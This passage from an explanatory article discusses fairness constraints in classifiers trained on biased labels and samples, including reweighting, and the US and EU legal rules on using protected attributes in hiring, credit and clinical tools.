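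The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because a developer who knew that the groups had equal rates would already know much of what the records don't show. If the rates really differ, the constraint may correct a bias that does not exist. Because of the fourth assumption, the correction may be unavailable where the law forbids using the group to predict, unless the other features reveal the group. The theorem also recovers only yes-or-no decisions, so a doctor could not use it to learn a patient's risk.

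### When the constraint does harm

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that the same constraint can do harm when label errors go in both directions. Suppose groups A and B are identical and half of each is truly positive. Group A's labels are correct, but 30% of group B's positives are labelled negative and 30% of its negatives are labelled positive. A group-blind classifier flags 90% of true positives and 10% of true negatives in both groups, so it treats them equally.

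However, the classifier appears to miss more positives in group B when measured against the recorded labels. Of group B's recorded positives, 30% are really negative, so the classifier flags only 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of them, against 90% in group A. A blind classifier can remove this apparent gap only by flagging actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate, which makes it useless (Theorem 1 in the paper).

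The researchers tested the problem on income data by flipping 30% of women's labels in both directions. Requiring equal opportunity reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, although the men's labels were unchanged. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they assume different kinds of error. In Blum and Stangl's case, every recorded positive in group B is real, so a classifier's success rate on recorded positives is correct. False positive labels make that rate misleading. Equal opportunity is therefore a more promising correction for missed diagnoses than for toxicity labels, where annotators wrongly mark harmless tweets in one dialect as offensive.

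A second theorem in Wang, Liu and Levy's paper gives a formula for the true gap that remains when recorded error rates are equal. The formula implies a gap in the share of true positives found even when missed cases are the only label errors, which conflicts with Blum and Stangl's result. The proof assumes that the classifier's answer is independent of the true label, given the recorded label. This assumption is generally false when recording errors do not depend on the features, so the formula is unreliable. The example with errors in both directions does not depend on the formula.

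Wang, Liu and Levy propose correcting both the training loss and the constraint for each group's estimated error rates, and report better accuracy and fairness in their experiments. But a developer who knows those rates well can already correct the risks directly, and inaccurate estimates may introduce a new error.

### Biased sampling

If people with the outcome enter the data at a different rate from people without it, developers can weight each person's record by 1 divided by the chance that someone like them enters the data. In the earlier example, where ill members of group B entered half as often as healthy ones, counting each ill person twice raises the recorded risk from 11.1% to the true 20%.

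The correct weights are hard to know. Blum and Stangl infer them by assuming that group B has the same rate of positives as group A, and prove that reweighting then corrects selection bias or label bias when only one is present. But if group B's true rate is 11.1%, the same calculation wrongly raises it to 20%.

Reweighting can also fail when both biases are present. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and group B has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified people. Two-thirds of the unqualified people never enter the data, which leaves 100. Half of the qualified people are then labelled unqualified. The data now show 50 qualified and 150 unqualified people, so a quarter of group B still appears qualified, as in group A. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, although half of the qualified people have the wrong label.

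Weighting cannot make up for people who are entirely missing from the data. If the data include no ill members of group B under 30, there are no records of them to weight more heavily. Large weights also make estimates less precise. By a standard approximation, a sample of 50 records with a weight of 1 and 10 records with a weight of 10 carries about as much information as 21 equally weighted records.

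Targeted data collection can fill such gaps and give small groups enough records for a model of their own. It does not help if the new records come from the same biased process, and it cannot remove a real conflict between the groups' risks. For borrowers with thin credit files, lenders need more information about each person, such as rent payments, rather than records on more people.

### US law on employment, education and credit

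The law often restricts using a person's group membership at prediction time, and sometimes restricts collecting it. Regulators reopened several of the relevant rules in 2025 and 2026, so developers should check the current text before relying on an exception.

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which covers neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts both in employment. A 1991 amendment also forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore generally cannot use the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues found most accurate for hiring tests. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions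 programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

Using the attribute only in training is less clearly unlawful. Lipton and colleagues note that this fits the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which left employers room to consider fairness when designing a test. But they argue that a model that can reconstruct the group from other features should be as legally suspect as one that is given the group directly.

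The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, forbid lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex when they assess an applicant. Lenders therefore cannot lawfully use a group-aware model or a split by race for credit scoring, even if it would be more accurate. They may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but not to the disadvantage of applicants aged 62 or over. Outside mortgages, they generally may not ask about race or sex, so lenders who want to audit a model often have to estimate race from names and addresses.

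Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. These changes reduce the legal pressure to correct a blind model with unequal effects, but they do not allow lenders to use race as an input.

### US rules on clinical tools

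The law leaves more room for corrections in medicine. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under that section covers clinical algorithms and other tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025, it required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

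The rule does not ban race as an input. A hospital could try to justify a group-aware cancer model with evidence that it predicts better for each group, which is the kind of check that Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend. But the specific duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. That duty might not cover a group-blind tool trained on medical costs, although the general ban on discrimination still does.

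A separate federal rule on certified health-record software lets clinicians see whether some predictive tools use attributes such as race. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing such requirements.

### The EU AI Act

European data protection law tightly restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. This can prevent developers from checking whether a model harms an ethnic group. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception in Article 10(5). Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, may process these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

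To use the data, providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access and reuse, not share the data with anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Act also requires them to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination but, as Ceccon and colleagues point out, does not specify how to do this in practice.

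The obligations for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and extending the exception to other AI systems.

The exception supports audits, reweighting and the use of group membership in training. It does not by itself authorise a model that needs a person's ethnicity for every prediction, because that would mean continually using sensitive data for a purpose other than detecting and correcting bias. A provider that finds a real difference in risk between ethnic groups may therefore be able to measure the harm from a group-blind model but not be allowed to use the most accurate remedy.
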